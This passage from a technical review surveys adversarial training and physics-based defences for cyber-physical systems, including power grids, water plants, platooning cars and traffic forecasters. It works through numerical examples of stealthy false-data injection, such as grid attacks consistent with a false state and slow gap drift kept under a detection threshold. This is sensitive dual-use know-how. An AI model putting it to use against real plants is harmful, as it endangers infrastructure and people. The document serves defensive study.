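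One way to enforce the law is to project after each gradient step, which means moving to the nearest falsification that satisfies it. The nearest point to (0.5 m/s, 0.5 m) is (0.545 m/s, 0.054 m). This speed error is slightly over its limit, so the trainer shrinks both errors in proportion, to 0.5 m/s and 0.05 m, because reducing the speed error alone would violate the law again. The nearest point also depends on the units. If the trainer counts 1 m/s as equivalent to 0.1 m, the projection gives 2.75 m/s and 0.275 m. Here, both projections shrink to the same point once the limits are applied, but with more readings the choice of units can change which attack the trainer finds.

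The projection removes 90% of the gap error and leaves the speed error unchanged. To make the gap look 2 m longer, the attacker now has to overstate the relative speed by 0.5 m/s for four seconds. A feasible attack on this car is therefore a slow drift in the reported gap, which an adversary that plans one decision at a time could easily fail to find.

A trainer can instead penalise violations. The adversary then maximises f(θ, x + δ) − λ·|residual|, where λ is the penalty per metre of residual. If each metre of gap error adds 2 to the loss, the adversary gains by breaking the physical law when λ is 1 but not when λ is 3. The right λ is rarely known beforehand, so many methods treat it as a Lagrange multiplier and raise it while the violation lasts. Penalties also suit nonlinear rules, for which projection can be difficult. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained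 Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) translates rules into penalties automatically: a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), and a = b becomes |a − b|. However, a penalty only discourages violations, so the finished attack still needs checking.

The third method falsifies the underlying state and recomputes the measurements from it. In the car, the adversary invents a leader that accelerates differently from the real one. An imaginary extra acceleration of 0.5 m/s² for two seconds produces a speed error of 1 m/s and a gap error of about 1 m, and all the readings agree with each other throughout.

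The equivalent attack on a power grid is well known, and Li and colleagues credit it to Liu, Ning and Reiter, who published it in 2009. In the simplified linear model, the readings are z = Hx, where x is the grid's state and H depends on its layout and equipment. An attacker who wants the operator to see the state x + c adds a = Hc to the readings. The state x + c then fits the false readings exactly as well as x fitted the true ones, so the state estimator's residual does not change. Recomputing the readings from the altered state always satisfies the equations, even nonlinear ones, but it may change readings at sensors the attacker does not control. The trainer has to rule out those changes separately.

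These calculations treat the law as exact, but a real check allows for noise. With a threshold of 0.3 m, an attacker can leave the speed unchanged and add 0.3 m to the gap error at every reading, which adds up to 3 m in one second. Li and colleagues allow for tolerance by replacing an equation with two inequalities. Training without this tolerance prepares the controller for much weaker attacks than the check would let through.

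### How much the laws hinder an attacker

ConAML (constrained adversarial machine learning), introduced by Li and colleagues in 2020, was an early attempt to build these laws into the search. As a shortcut to avoid projection, it moves some compromised readings along the gradient and recomputes the rest from the laws. If a step would break an inequality, it goes back and treats that inequality as an equation for the next step.

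The shortcut can lower the loss when it should raise it. This happens when it is applied to an example that Li and colleagues use to explain how a law changes the direction of the search. The example has the law 2x + y = 2, a loss of 2x² + 2y² and a starting point of x = 0.4, y = 1.2. The gradient there is (1.6, 4.8), and its projection onto the line is (−1.6, 3.2), which raises the loss. If x follows the gradient and y is recomputed from the law, the step is (1.6, −3.2), the opposite of the projection. Letting y follow the gradient and recomputing x raises the loss in this case. Li and colleagues avoided projection because neural networks are not convex, but projection only requires the set of permitted readings to be convex, which linear laws guarantee. Anyone who trains with the shortcut should check that each step increases the loss.

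ConAML also handles sensors the attacker cannot read. It fills in their readings with samples from past data and searches for one falsification that works for most of the samples.

Li and colleagues first attacked a false-data detector on a simulated grid with 39 buses and 46 power-flow readings. The detector was 98.3% accurate before the attack. Their weakest attacker could not see the detector or the uncompromised readings, so it planned the attack on a substitute model trained on similar data. With control of 10, 13 or 15 readings, this attacker cut the share of false data the detector caught to 14%, 4% and 28% respectively. Controlling more readings did not always help the attacker, because the false readings then had to obey more physical laws. The second test used data from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant. The same kind of attacker controlled up to seven flow meters and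 cut the detection rate to between 1% and 2%.

When an attacker with full knowledge of the detector had to obey physical laws, the injected errors were 12% to 41% smaller in the grid and about three-quarters smaller in the waterworks. The laws permit larger errors than these, since the search stops as soon as it fools the detector. The waterworks detector was also easy to fool because it had learned to distinguish normal readings from readings with random noise added.

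Nishad and colleagues use penalties instead. In outline, their Constrained Adversarial Perturbation minimises

½‖δ‖² + Σ (λⱼvⱼ + ½ρⱼvⱼ²)

plus similar terms that penalise a failure to fool the model. Here vⱼ is the amount by which the readings break rule j. The multiplier λⱼ rises while the rule stays broken, and so does the weight ρⱼ, up to a cap. Either kind of penalty could work alone, but a squared penalty would need an enormous weight to enforce the rules, which makes the search unstable.

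The table shows the share of attacks that fooled a detector and satisfied the rules, for SWaT and for WADI, a similar small water distribution system. MoEvA2 is an evolutionary search by Simonetto and colleagues. It starts from copies of the true readings, mutates and combines them, and keeps the versions that best fool the model, stay close to the original readings and satisfy the rules.

| Attack | SWaT | WADI |
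|---|---|---|
| *A separate falsification for each example* | | |
| PGD, ignores the rules | 32.8% | 1.0% |
| MoEvA2 | 89.0% | 3.8% |
| Constrained Adversarial Perturbation | 91.2% | 25.6% |
| *One falsification for all examples* | | |
| Standard method, ignores the rules | 0% | 0% |
| ConAML | 10.7% | 1.1% |
| Constrained Adversarial Perturbation | 49.6% | 12.2% |

The attacker clearly did worse when it ignored the rules, but the rules in this test were statistical patterns in normal readings, not laws of flow. Nishad and colleagues looked for a combination of readings that stays close to zero in normal operation, and required the false data to keep it below its normal average plus one standard deviation. If that combination follows a bell curve, about one in six normal readings would fail the same test. The attacks in the lower half of the table started from normal readings and made the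 detector flag them as anomalies, so they would cause false alarms, which is a different danger from hiding an attack. MoEvA2 nearly caught up when given a much larger search budget, reaching 90.0% on SWaT and 28.0% on WADI, so part of its deficit was due to slowness.

Simonetto and colleagues obtained a starker result with known rules. On loan applications, PGD fooled a neural network in 22% of cases, but its attacks never satisfied all the rules. After a mathematical solver repaired them, none fooled the network. Adding penalties for broken rules to the search raised the success rate to 9.9%, and MoEvA2 reached 97.5%. On botnet traffic (the network activity of hijacked computers), where the gradients of the 360 rules pulled in conflicting directions, the penalty method never succeeded and MoEvA2 always did. The rules therefore hindered the gradient searches far more than they protected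 the model, so a trainer who relies on a gradient search may mistake a failed search for a safe model.

### RADAR: a constrained adversary for controllers

All of these targets are classifiers. *Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Amiri, 2026) applies a similar idea to controllers, in a method called RADAR. Its sole author is Sayed Mahbub Hasan Amiri of Dhaka Residential Model College in Bangladesh. The abstract reports up to 35% higher worst-case reward and over 80% fewer safety violations than strong alternatives.

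RADAR adds a safety limit to the contest between controller and adversary:

max over π, min over ξ, of J_r(π, ξ), subject to max over ξ of J_c(π, ξ) ≤ d₀

Training combines two goals, earning reward and limiting safety cost, in the quantity J_r − λ(J_c − d₀). Here J_r is the expected total reward, J_c is the expected total safety cost, such as the number of time steps spent outside the lane, d₀ is the permitted cost, and λ is a Lagrange multiplier. The controller π learns to raise this quantity and the adversary ξ learns to lower it, with two adversary updates for every controller update. After each round, λ rises if the safety cost was above d₀ and falls if it was below.

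RADAR simplifies the stated problem by training a single adversary both to reduce the reward and to cause violations. The attack that most reduces the reward may not be the one that causes the most violations, so RADAR cannot guarantee that the controller stays within the safety limit in the worst case. Amiri acknowledges that the method offers no formal guarantee.

The "recurrent latent dynamics model" described in the abstract is, in the method, an adversary built as a recurrent neural network. Its inputs are the plant's true state, the controller's last action and its own last disturbance. Its memory lets it sustain a push or build up a drift over many steps, which is the kind of attack needed in the car example.

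RADAR's physical constraints are much weaker than its abstract suggests. It only clips each disturbance to a sensor or actuator limit. The first of its two simulated tasks is keeping a car in its lane. The adversary adds up to 0.1 radians to the steering command, so this task involves no false data. The second task is voltage control on a 14-bus grid, where the adversary shifts each voltage reading by up to 5% of the nominal value. The false voltages need not satisfy the power-flow equations, so this is a norm-bounded attack.

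The headline figures also depend on the choice of baseline, which is a version of RARL, the force-adversary method from the previous section, with no safety limit. Amiri also tested RSRL, which combines adversarial training with a safety limit but has no memory in its adversary. In lane-keeping, RADAR's worst-case reward was 221.7, 7% higher than RSRL's 207.8. Its share of unsafe time steps was 4.2% against RSRL's 5.8% in lane-keeping, and 5.6% against 6.9% in voltage control. Its nominal reward was 1% to 2% below that of a controller trained without attacks.

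Even these smaller gains are hard to rely on. Amiri defines the lane-keeping reward as the negative square of the car's distance from the centre of the lane, which can never be positive, yet reports rewards above 200. Amiri also reports in one passage that RADAR's worst-case reward is 1.8 times RARL's under the strongest attack, but in another that the largest advantage is 35%. The experiments are well designed in some respects, with five training runs per method and a newly trained adversary for each test. Amiri attributes the small loss in nominal performance partly to restricting the adversary to possible attacks, but never compares training with and without the physical limits. RADAR is a reasonable way to set up the problem, but the results provide almost no evidence on whether the limits help.

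### Can unrealistic attacks prepare a model for real ones?

Restricting the adversary to physically possible attacks may improve robustness in practice. A model that withstood every error up to ε would also withstand the feasible ones, but the search finds only some of the damaging errors. A real attacker may also go far beyond ε at a few sensors.

The question matters because realistic attacks can be slow to generate. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) found that realistic attacks took between 4 and 22,650 times as long to generate as unrealistic ones. They trained classifiers for three tasks on each kind of attack and tested them against a realistic one. For film reviews, the realistic attack replaced words with synonyms, while the unrealistic one misspelled them. For botnet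 traffic, the realistic attack obeyed the rules of network communication. For malware, it altered actual program files and ran them to check that they still worked. PGD generated the unrealistic examples for botnet traffic and malware.

The table shows the share of realistic attacks that each model classified correctly.

| Task | No hardening | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
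| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris data) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing the changes each attack made. In the botnet data, every PGD example broke the rules, but PGD changed the data in nearly the same direction as the realistic attack and relied most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one port. In the malware data, the directions were much less alike, and the realistic attack made far larger changes. Quadrupling the number of unrealistic examples did not help. The malware classifier was a random forest, which has no gradient, so the PGD examples came from a separate neural network, which may partly explain why they were so ineffective.

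It cannot explain the failure of MoEvA2, which does not need gradients. Its malware examples satisfied every rule the researchers wrote, but the rules could not guarantee that a working program with those features existed. Training on them left accuracy against the realistic attack at 75.8%, slightly below that of the unhardened model. This is the study's most worrying result for a plant, because an engineer's list of balance equations and device limits may be incomplete in the same way.

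Training on feasible examples is also not enough if the search for them is weak. When Simonetto and colleagues retrained their loan classifier on feasible examples from penalised PGD, the success rate of the MoEvA2 attack fell only from 97.5% to 94.9%. Retraining on the same number of MoEvA2's own examples lowered it to 85.2%. The test attacks could make changes four times as large as those in training, a harder test than the voltage controller faced.

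Later work has not settled the dispute. *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (2024) studied detectors of web addresses that malware generates automatically. Training on altered internal representations of the addresses, which no attacker could submit directly, improved robustness to all but one family of the corresponding attacks with real addresses. Training on real adversarial addresses worked well against that family. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that keeping inputs within valid ranges leaves fewer possible attacks on network-traffic models, but the valid attacks often do more damage and can transfer from one model to another.

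The case for using realistic attacks is stronger in testing than in training. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared more than 200 classifiers for fields such as finance, medicine and security. Among models with ordinary training, robustness to attacks that ignored the rules of the domain was unrelated to robustness to attacks that followed them. Unrealistic examples may be enough for training, but checking whether the training worked still requires realistic ones.

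### Nominal cost and missing rules

The other argument for restricting the adversary is that it should preserve nominal performance, since the model has fewer errors to tolerate. Some evidence supports this. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) limited how far a simulated adversary could move its data when training a classifier. Performance depended much less on the starting point of training than with an unrestricted adversary, so finding a good model took fewer attempts.

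In the botnet experiment, by contrast, training on realistic attacks lowered nominal performance more than training on PGD examples did on one dataset, Virut. The model's score for separating botnet from normal traffic was 80.0 out of 100 without hardening, 78.8 after training on PGD examples and 71.9 after training on realistic ones. Both hardened models withstood every realistic attack. The difference probably arose because Dyrmishi and colleagues stopped PGD as soon as it fooled the model, whereas the realistic attack typically moved the data about four times as far. The loss of nominal performance depends on how far the training attacks move the data as well as on how many attacks the rules permit. A test of whether adding physical laws to the search improves training therefore needs to compare adversaries of similar strength.

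A wrong rule can do more harm than a missing one. Suppose the trainer of the car's controller assumes that the attacker can falsify the gap but not the relative speed. If the first gap reading is accurate and the law holds exactly, every later gap reading must be accurate too. The adversary then has no permitted attack, and adversarial training becomes ordinary training. A real attacker who can falsify the speed by 0.5 m/s could then create the 2 m error described earlier in four seconds, without leaving any residual, and the controller was never trained on such errors.

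Rules can also go out of date. The matrix H in the power-grid example depends on which lines are in service, so switching a line changes which false readings look consistent. A controller trained only on the old layout was therefore trained against the wrong set of attacks. Training on many layouts would cover more cases, as would letting the adversary violate each law by at least as much as the running check tolerates. Both enlarge the set of attacks again and so lose some of the expected benefit to nominal performance.

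## Putting physical rules inside the model

Physical laws can constrain the model itself as well as the attacks used to train it. A network trained only on examples may satisfy Kirchhoff's law on readings similar to those examples but violate it on others. Engineers can build the law in at four places.

The three current meters from the first section show how these differ. If an attacker raises the first reading from 10 to 11 amperes, the readings violate the physical law by 1 ampere.

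| Where the rule goes | When it acts | What happens to the readings 11, 6 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the training loss | Training only | Nothing: the trained model receives them unchanged |
| Residual as an input | Training and operation | The model also receives 11 − 6 − 4 = 1 |
| Projection | Usually operation only | The nearest lawful readings, 10.67, 6.33 and 4.33, replace them |
| Learned repair | Training and operation | A second network estimates the true readings, with the rule as a guide |

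The projected readings obey the law exactly, but the projection has removed only a third of the false ampere and added a third of an ampere to each of the two correct readings. A violation of Kirchhoff's law shows that some meter is wrong, but not which one. A learned repair can do better because it also uses what the currents usually look like.

### A penalty on the physical residual

A network trained with a penalty on the physical residual of its outputs is a physics-informed neural network. Combined with adversarial training, the loss is

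L = L_task + β·L_attack + λ·L_physics

L_task is the error on true data, L_attack is the error on the most damaging data the search can find, and L_physics is the average squared residual. Raising β improves performance under attack but usually worsens nominal performance. Raising λ makes the outputs more consistent with the equations but may worsen their fit to the data.

A very large λ can ruin a model, because outputs can obey a physical law and still be useless. For example, predicting zero flow in every pipe conserves mass. The equations are also only approximate in a real plant, where pipes leak and a power line's resistance changes with temperature. The choice of units matters too, because expressing a residual in watts instead of kilowatts multiplies its square by a million.

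Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Power System State Estimation using Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained a physics-informed network to estimate a grid's voltages from the power entering or leaving at each bus. When an attacker manipulated the data at one critical bus, the network was up to 93% more accurate than an equivalent network without the physical terms. It was also up to 83% more accurate on held-back data from the training set, so much of its advantage under attack may reflect better estimation in general.

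The physical term in this study also depends on the data more than its name suggests. It measures the difference between the currents implied by the estimated voltages and those implied by the true voltages, both calculated from the same matrix of line properties. So it is in effect the ordinary voltage error, reweighted by the layout of the grid.

*Learning Without Adversarial Training*, by the same group, penalises a genuine inconsistency. Its network outputs voltages and cleaned-up power readings, and the residual is the difference between the cleaned-up readings and the power flows that the voltages would produce. Training also adjusts the weight w on each loss term L by minimising ½wL − ½ log w, which is smallest when w = 1/L. A term that falls from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore tends to gain ten times the weight, within fixed bounds. An extra penalty discourages the weights on the physical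 terms from falling too far below the others.

The researchers trained the network on clean data from a simulated grid with 118 buses, then tested it on false readings that satisfied the power-flow equations to within a small tolerance. Its error was 55% lower than that of a network with fixed weights and 72% lower than that of a network that used the final learned weights from the start. The second comparison suggests that the order of learning matters. The physical terms dominated for about the first 20 of 100 passes through the data, and the data terms dominated after that.

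The comparison shows that the weighting matters. It does not show how much the physics contributed or whether it can replace adversarial training, because every network had a physical penalty and none had adversarial training. The equations alone could not have exposed these attacks, because the false readings were consistent with a false state of the grid. The resistance the network did show probably came from its training data, which pull its estimates towards ordinary states.

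Physical laws are harder to build into a controller than into an estimator, because a command to open a valve cannot break a physical law the way an estimated voltage can. Training therefore has no physical residual to penalise unless the controller also predicts what the plant will do next.

### Why a small residual does not protect an attacked input

Training reduces the residual only on the training inputs. Suppose two sensors always agree in the training data, and the correct output is their average. A model that computes 10.5·x₁ − 9.5·x₂ is right on every training input, so a physical penalty would be zero. If an attacker raises the first reading by 0.05 and lowers the second by the same amount, the average stays the same but the output rises by 1.

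In *StablePDENet*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured failures of this kind in networks that solve physical equations. In the heat-equation test, the networks take the temperature at 101 points along a rod and predict the temperature along it at later times. The networks learned from the equations alone, without solved examples.

One network was trained to minimise the physical residual on clean inputs. A second was trained to minimise it on inputs that PGD had altered to make the residual as large as possible. A third also had a sensitivity penalty, which is high when a small change in the input causes a large change in the residual. The table gives their relative errors, averaged over five training runs, first on clean inputs and then under the weaker of two attacks.

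| Equation | Physics loss only | With adversarial training | With sensitivity penalty too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1.2% → 54.0% | 2.0% → 5.3% | 2.3% → 2.7% |
| Poisson (steady state under a given load) | 6.6% → 791% | 2.6% → 4.1% | 1.5% → 2.6% |
| Burgers (steep fronts in a fluid) | 6.4% → 43.4% | 7.3% → 15.1% | 7.2% → 9.6% |
| Helmholtz (steady waves) | 32.6% → 34.7% | 9.0% → 8.6% | 6.5% → 6.1% |

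Physics loss alone gave very little protection in the first three tests. In the heat test, the network amplified the attacker's change about 85 times as much as real heat flow would. Real heat flow quickly smooths out a jagged temperature profile, but the network had trained only on smooth profiles, so it had not learned this.

The Helmholtz test fits that explanation. The attacker could change only the strengths of the ten smooth waves that made up the training inputs, and the attack barely affected the physics-only network, although that network was already inaccurate. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026) describes the same mismatch in similar networks. When the input is altered, a conventional solver's answer stays almost the same, while the network's answer diverges.

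The comparison favours the two hardened networks, because Huang and colleagues designed each attack against the physics-only network and then applied it unchanged to the others. Attacks aimed at the hardened networks would probably have done more damage. Still, the physics-only network did fail, and hardening avoided that failure with little loss of accuracy. Clean error rose by about one percentage point on the heat and Burgers equations and fell on the other two.

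Ordinary adversarial training reduces a model's sensitivity to everything, whereas the sensitivity penalty discourages only reactions that the equations do not justify. The network can therefore still respond strongly where the physical system does. Applying this idea to a controller is not straightforward, because no law of physics prescribes how strongly a car should brake.

These tests also differ from false data injection. Huang and colleagues scored each network against the correct solution for the altered input, because a rod that starts at a different temperature cools differently. An attacker who falsifies a thermometer reading doesn't change the rod's temperature, so even a perfect solver given that reading would predict the wrong cooling for the actual rod.

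The equations themselves can also be wrong. *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) studies corrupted physical parameters, which the training loss includes as if they were correct. If someone raises the recorded resistance of a wire by 10%, a network can satisfy Ohm's law with that value and still predict a current 9% too low. Its residual is zero because the residual is calculated with the same wrong resistance. The proposed safeguard recalculates the loss after training with a range of parameter values to find which one best explains the network's behaviour.

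### The residual as an input

A model that receives the residual as an input can learn how large a residual is normal in each situation. Homaei, Khazrak and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Attention Networks with Physical Constraints for Anomaly Detection*, use this idea to detect attacks on water networks. For each junction they calculate

mass violation = |inflow − outflow − local demand| / inflow

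If 10 litres a second enter a junction, 6 leave through pipes and customers there use 3, the violation is 0.1. A similar formula compares the drop in pressure along a pipe with the drop expected from its flow and roughness. The detector combines these values with the raw readings from the past 24 hours and learns how much weight to give each neighbouring junction.

The detector reached an F1 score of 0.979 on BATADAL, a standard set of simulated attacks on a town's water supply. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and a perfect score is 1. The best earlier entry, which compares readings with a hydraulic simulation and applies fixed thresholds, scored 0.946. The gap grew when the assumed roughness of the pipes was wrong.

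| Detector | Correct roughness | 15% too low | 15% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residuals as inputs | 0.979 | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| Simulation with fixed thresholds | 0.946 | 0.828 | 0.819 |

A wrong roughness value shifts many residuals at once. Some of them cross a fixed threshold, whereas a trained detector can still identify a junction that stands out from its neighbours. Errors of 20% in the assumed demand had a similar effect, lowering the new detector's score by 2.1 points and the older one's by 9.9. Without retraining, the new detector averaged 0.925 on three other water networks, compared with 0.805 for the older one.

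The residuals had to be divided by the inflow to be useful. Without this step, the score fell to 0.917, below the 0.930 that the detector reached with no physical inputs. A residual of 1 litre a second is small for a main but large for a side street, so the raw values may have hurt detection more than they helped.

Homaei and colleagues also add a physical penalty to the training loss and report a score of 0.964 without it. But as printed, the penalty depends only on the readings, not on the network's output, so it cannot affect what the network learns. The 1.5-point difference may just be variation between training runs, and if so, other small differences in the study may be too.

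The greater weakness is that the detector calculates its residuals from readings the attacker may have falsified. In a sample of 200 cases, the two physical inputs accounted for 73% of the influence on its output. A physically feasible attack would keep both close to zero, removing most of the evidence. Homaei and colleagues did not test adaptive attackers. *BALLAST*, a later paper by an overlapping team (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026), places the detector among defences that use physics to filter data but take no protective action.

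### Repairing the readings: LogiC-Diff

In *LOGIC-DIFF*, An, Stankovic and Ma (2026) go further and try to restore the true readings. Their system, LogiC-Diff, protects a forecaster that uses the last 24 hours of data from around Los Angeles to predict the next six. The data cover traffic flow, road occupancy, speed and four measures of air pollution.

A balance equation such as Kirchhoff's relates readings taken at the same moment. LogiC-Diff also uses rules about how readings change over time, written in Signal Temporal Logic. This formal language combines conditions such as "speed is at least 40" with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The examples in the table are simplified.

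| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | Speed always stays between 40 and 120 km/h |
| Correlation | Whenever traffic is heavy, nitrogen dioxide is above a set level |
| Propagation | One road does not become congested until the next one does |
| Smoothness | Average flow does not jump between one period and the next |
| Delay | After traffic peaks, pollution peaks within three hours |
| Recovery | Speed eventually returns to its normal range and stays there |

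Few of these rules are laws of physics. A road has a maximum capacity, but the link between traffic and pollution is a statistical pattern, and An and colleagues learn the thresholds from data. If such a pattern changes, for instance because more people drive electric cars, the rule based on it becomes wrong.

#### One projection by hand

Suppose a rule requires speed always to be at least 40 km/h, and the readings for four hours are 62, 58, 20 and 61 km/h. The third reading is false, and the true speed was 60. Subtracting 40 from each reading gives margins of 22, 18, −20 and 21. The score for an "always" rule is the lowest margin, here −20, and a negative score means the readings break the rule.

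The projection makes the smallest total change that satisfies the rule, so it raises 20 to 40 and leaves the other readings unchanged. An "eventually" rule needs only one suitable reading. If speed had to reach 65 at some point, the projection would raise the 62, which is closest. When there are several rules, LogiC-Diff applies them one after another, and a later change can break an earlier rule.

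The repaired reading of 40 is still 20 below the truth. A projection stops at the edge of the permitted range, and true readings mostly lie well inside it. LogiC-Diff therefore adds a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data. It receives both the suspect readings and the projected ones and estimates the clean readings. The system then blends the two results:

repaired reading = α × diffusion estimate + (1 − α) × projected reading

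Training sets the weight α. If the diffusion model estimates 56 and α is 0.75, the repaired reading is 0.75 × 56 + 0.25 × 40 = 52. The forecaster uses this value. LogiC-Diff then repairs the forecast the same way, with a second set of rules and a second diffusion model.

All the parts train together on a loss that sums the forecasting error, the errors of the two diffusion models and two small penalties for broken rules. The method therefore combines a penalty, the first kind of defence in this section, with projection and learned repair.

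#### Forecasting error under attack

The table shows the mean squared forecasting error on the Los Angeles data, in squared standard deviations. An error of 0.154 means a forecast is typically off by about 0.4 standard deviations.

| Defence | No attack | Auto-PGD | Random false data | Replay | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.154 | 0.325 | 0.197 | 0.538 | 0.469 |
| Logic penalty in training only | 0.164 | 0.317 | 0.207 | 0.551 | 0.470 |
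| Standard adversarial training | 0.172 | 0.226 | 0.175 | 0.459 | 0.484 |
| TRADES | 0.200 | 0.244 | 0.205 | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Diffusion repair without rules | 0.157 | 0.300 | 0.186 | 0.525 | 0.473 |
| LogiC-Diff | 0.155 | 0.197 | 0.162 | 0.207 | 0.246 |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that explicitly balances accuracy on clean data against stability under attack. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and restarts several times. This attack may change all 168 readings, but only by about 0.08 standard deviations each if it spreads the change evenly. The replay attack replaces the last 12 hours of readings with the first 12, and dropout sets long stretches of readings to zero.

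On its own, the logic penalty reduced the error under Auto-PGD by only about 2%, and it made the forecasts slightly worse under every other attack and when there was no attack. This matches the finding from the equation-solving networks that obeying rules on the training data does not make a model robust to altered data.

Adversarial training helped against gradient attacks similar to those used in training, but not against dropout. LogiC-Diff had the lowest error under every attack, with almost no loss of nominal performance. Under ordinary PGD, its error was modestly lower than that of standard adversarial training (0.197 against 0.226). The largest gains came under replay and dropout, which disturb the pattern over time.

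Most of the benefit came from repairing the input. Without the input rules, the error under PGD rose from 0.197 to 0.250, higher than with standard adversarial training, and the error under dropout doubled to 0.496. Removing the output rules raised the PGD error only to 0.203. Output rules can make a forecast plausible, but they cannot recover information that the attack has destroyed.

It is less clear how much simple projection achieves, because An and colleagues report conflicting results. Their table gives a PGD error of 0.225 when the only defence is to project the forecast onto the output rules, which matches adversarial training without any retraining. In the text, they give 0.322 for the same test and conclude that projection alone hardly helps. The table also shows that LogiC-Diff does better, at 0.173, when a strict projection follows it, but in the text they describe that variant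 as weaker than the full system.

#### New attacks, drones and bad rules

Adversarial training often fails when the real attack differs from the one used in training. An and colleagues trained models on dropout attacks and tested them on replay attacks, and vice versa. The adversarially trained models did worse than an undefended one. LogiC-Diff, trained and tested the same way, had errors of 0.275 under replay and 0.276 under dropout, which were 53% and 45% lower than those of the best adversarially trained model. When they switched between two gradient attacks, the gain was only 8% in one direction and 18% in the other.

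They also tested an attacker who could alter only the pollution readings but wanted to spoil the traffic forecast. With two of the four pollution series under the attacker's control, the error was 0.123 for LogiC-Diff, 0.175 for TRADES and 0.254 without a defence.

A second dataset contains 47 flights of a small fixed-wing drone, with readings such as speed, altitude, roll and throttle. LogiC-Diff had the lowest error under six of eight attacks. Under replay, its error was 0.332, compared with 1.139 for TRADES, the best alternative. Standard adversarial training did slightly better than LogiC-Diff against random false data (0.155 versus 0.161) and against one of the gradient attacks.

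Loose or missing rules did little harm, but rules that were too tight, contradictory or taken from the wrong setting clearly made the forecasts worse. The same asymmetry appears when a trainer uses physical laws to restrict an adversary. A wrong rule replaces a true reading with a false one, rather than just leaving a false reading in place as a loose rule does.

#### Where the rules got their information

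The way An and colleagues set the rules casts doubt on some of these results. In the drone tests and several of the additional traffic tests, including the one with altered pollution readings, they calculated the permitted range for each input from the unattacked version of that same input, over windows of just two time steps.

In the worked example, the true speeds in the second and third hours were 58 and 60. A range taken from those two values would be 58 to 60, and the projection would raise the false reading of 20 to 58 instead of 40. The range would therefore already contain most of the correct answer. An and colleagues acknowledge that an operator under attack would have no such clean reference. They also set the output rules for the additional tests from the true outcomes of 2,000 test cases, which may explain why strict projection of the forecast did so well.

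The LogiC-Diff paper describes the main system's rules as learned from clean training data, but the dropout result is hard to reconcile with this. At the strength used, every sensor lost 20 of its 24 hours, yet adding the input rules halved the forecasting error. General rules about traffic could hardly replace that much missing data, especially since a zero in standardised data is an average reading and breaks few range rules. The main tests may therefore have used ranges from the clean test inputs too. Until someone repeats them with rules taken only from the training period, the large gains under replay and dropout are best read as what LogiC-Diff could achieve with nearly perfect rules.

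An and colleagues also report how many rules each forecast satisfies. Under replay attacks, forecasts satisfied 88.5% of the rules with LogiC-Diff and 80.5% without a defence. LogiC-Diff's high score is partly a result of its design, because it enforces the same kinds of rules. Strict projection satisfies all the rules by construction, but its forecasts under PGD were less accurate than LogiC-Diff's.

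Finally, LogiC-Diff protects a forecaster that works with hourly data. A controller would have to repair its readings at every step, within its time limit, and each repair would affect the plant's next state. It would also face real emergencies. If a crash slows traffic to 20 km/h, the rule in the worked example would also raise that true reading to 40 km/h, and a controller relying on it would keep sending cars towards the jam.

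## Checking measurements against a physical model while the system runs

A system can compare suspect readings with a physical model and, when the two disagree, stop relying on the readings instead of repairing them. This check runs alongside the trained model without changing it, so an engineer can add the check to equipment already in service.

### From prediction to fallback

The defence repeats the same steps with every new reading:

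1. Predict the reading from earlier ones, using a physical model.
2. Subtract the prediction from the reading to get the physical residual.
3. Compare the residual, or a running total of residuals, with a threshold.
4. Combine the result with the verdict of a trained detector.
5. If the combined verdict is "attack", switch to a safer control mode.

The best way to combine two detectors' alarms depends on whether missed attacks or false alarms are worse. Suppose each detector misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal readings, and their mistakes are independent. If either alarm is enough, the pair misses 1% of attacks and flags about 2% of normal readings. If both alarms are required, the pair flags 0.01% of normal readings but misses 19% of attacks. Real detectors are rarely independent, because they often share sensors and an attacker can try to fool both at once.

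The safer mode must not depend on the suspect data. Cars in a platoon, a string of vehicles that drive close together, normally use cooperative adaptive cruise control, which relies on radio messages from the cars ahead. If the messages look false, a car can fall back to ordinary adaptive cruise control, which uses only the car's own sensors. According to *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (2024), cars then have less information about their neighbours' planned movements and need wider gaps. The fallback also doesn't protect against an attacker who has falsified the radar readings.

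### How noise sets the threshold

Designers usually allow for sensor noise by choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate and setting the threshold to match the spread of normal residuals, as *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (2020) describes.

In the car-following example, the threshold was 0.3 m. If normal residuals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, 0.27% of them exceed the threshold. The radar takes ten readings a second, so the car would have a false alarm about every 37 seconds. With a better radar that reduced the standard deviation to 0.06 m, the same threshold would produce one false alarm in about 48 hours of driving.

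Real residuals may not follow a normal distribution, so engineers often use past data to set the detection threshold. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025), for example, tunes its detectors on historical residuals. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets an attacker inject larger errors undetected.

### Adding up small residuals

Suppose an attacker makes the reported gap grow by an extra 0.02 m with each reading. The check predicts each gap from the previous reported one, so each residual is only 0.02 m, far below the threshold. After 10 seconds the car ahead appears 2 m farther away than it is.

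A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, can catch this drift. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives the formula as

S_{k+1} = max(0, S_k + r_k − δ)

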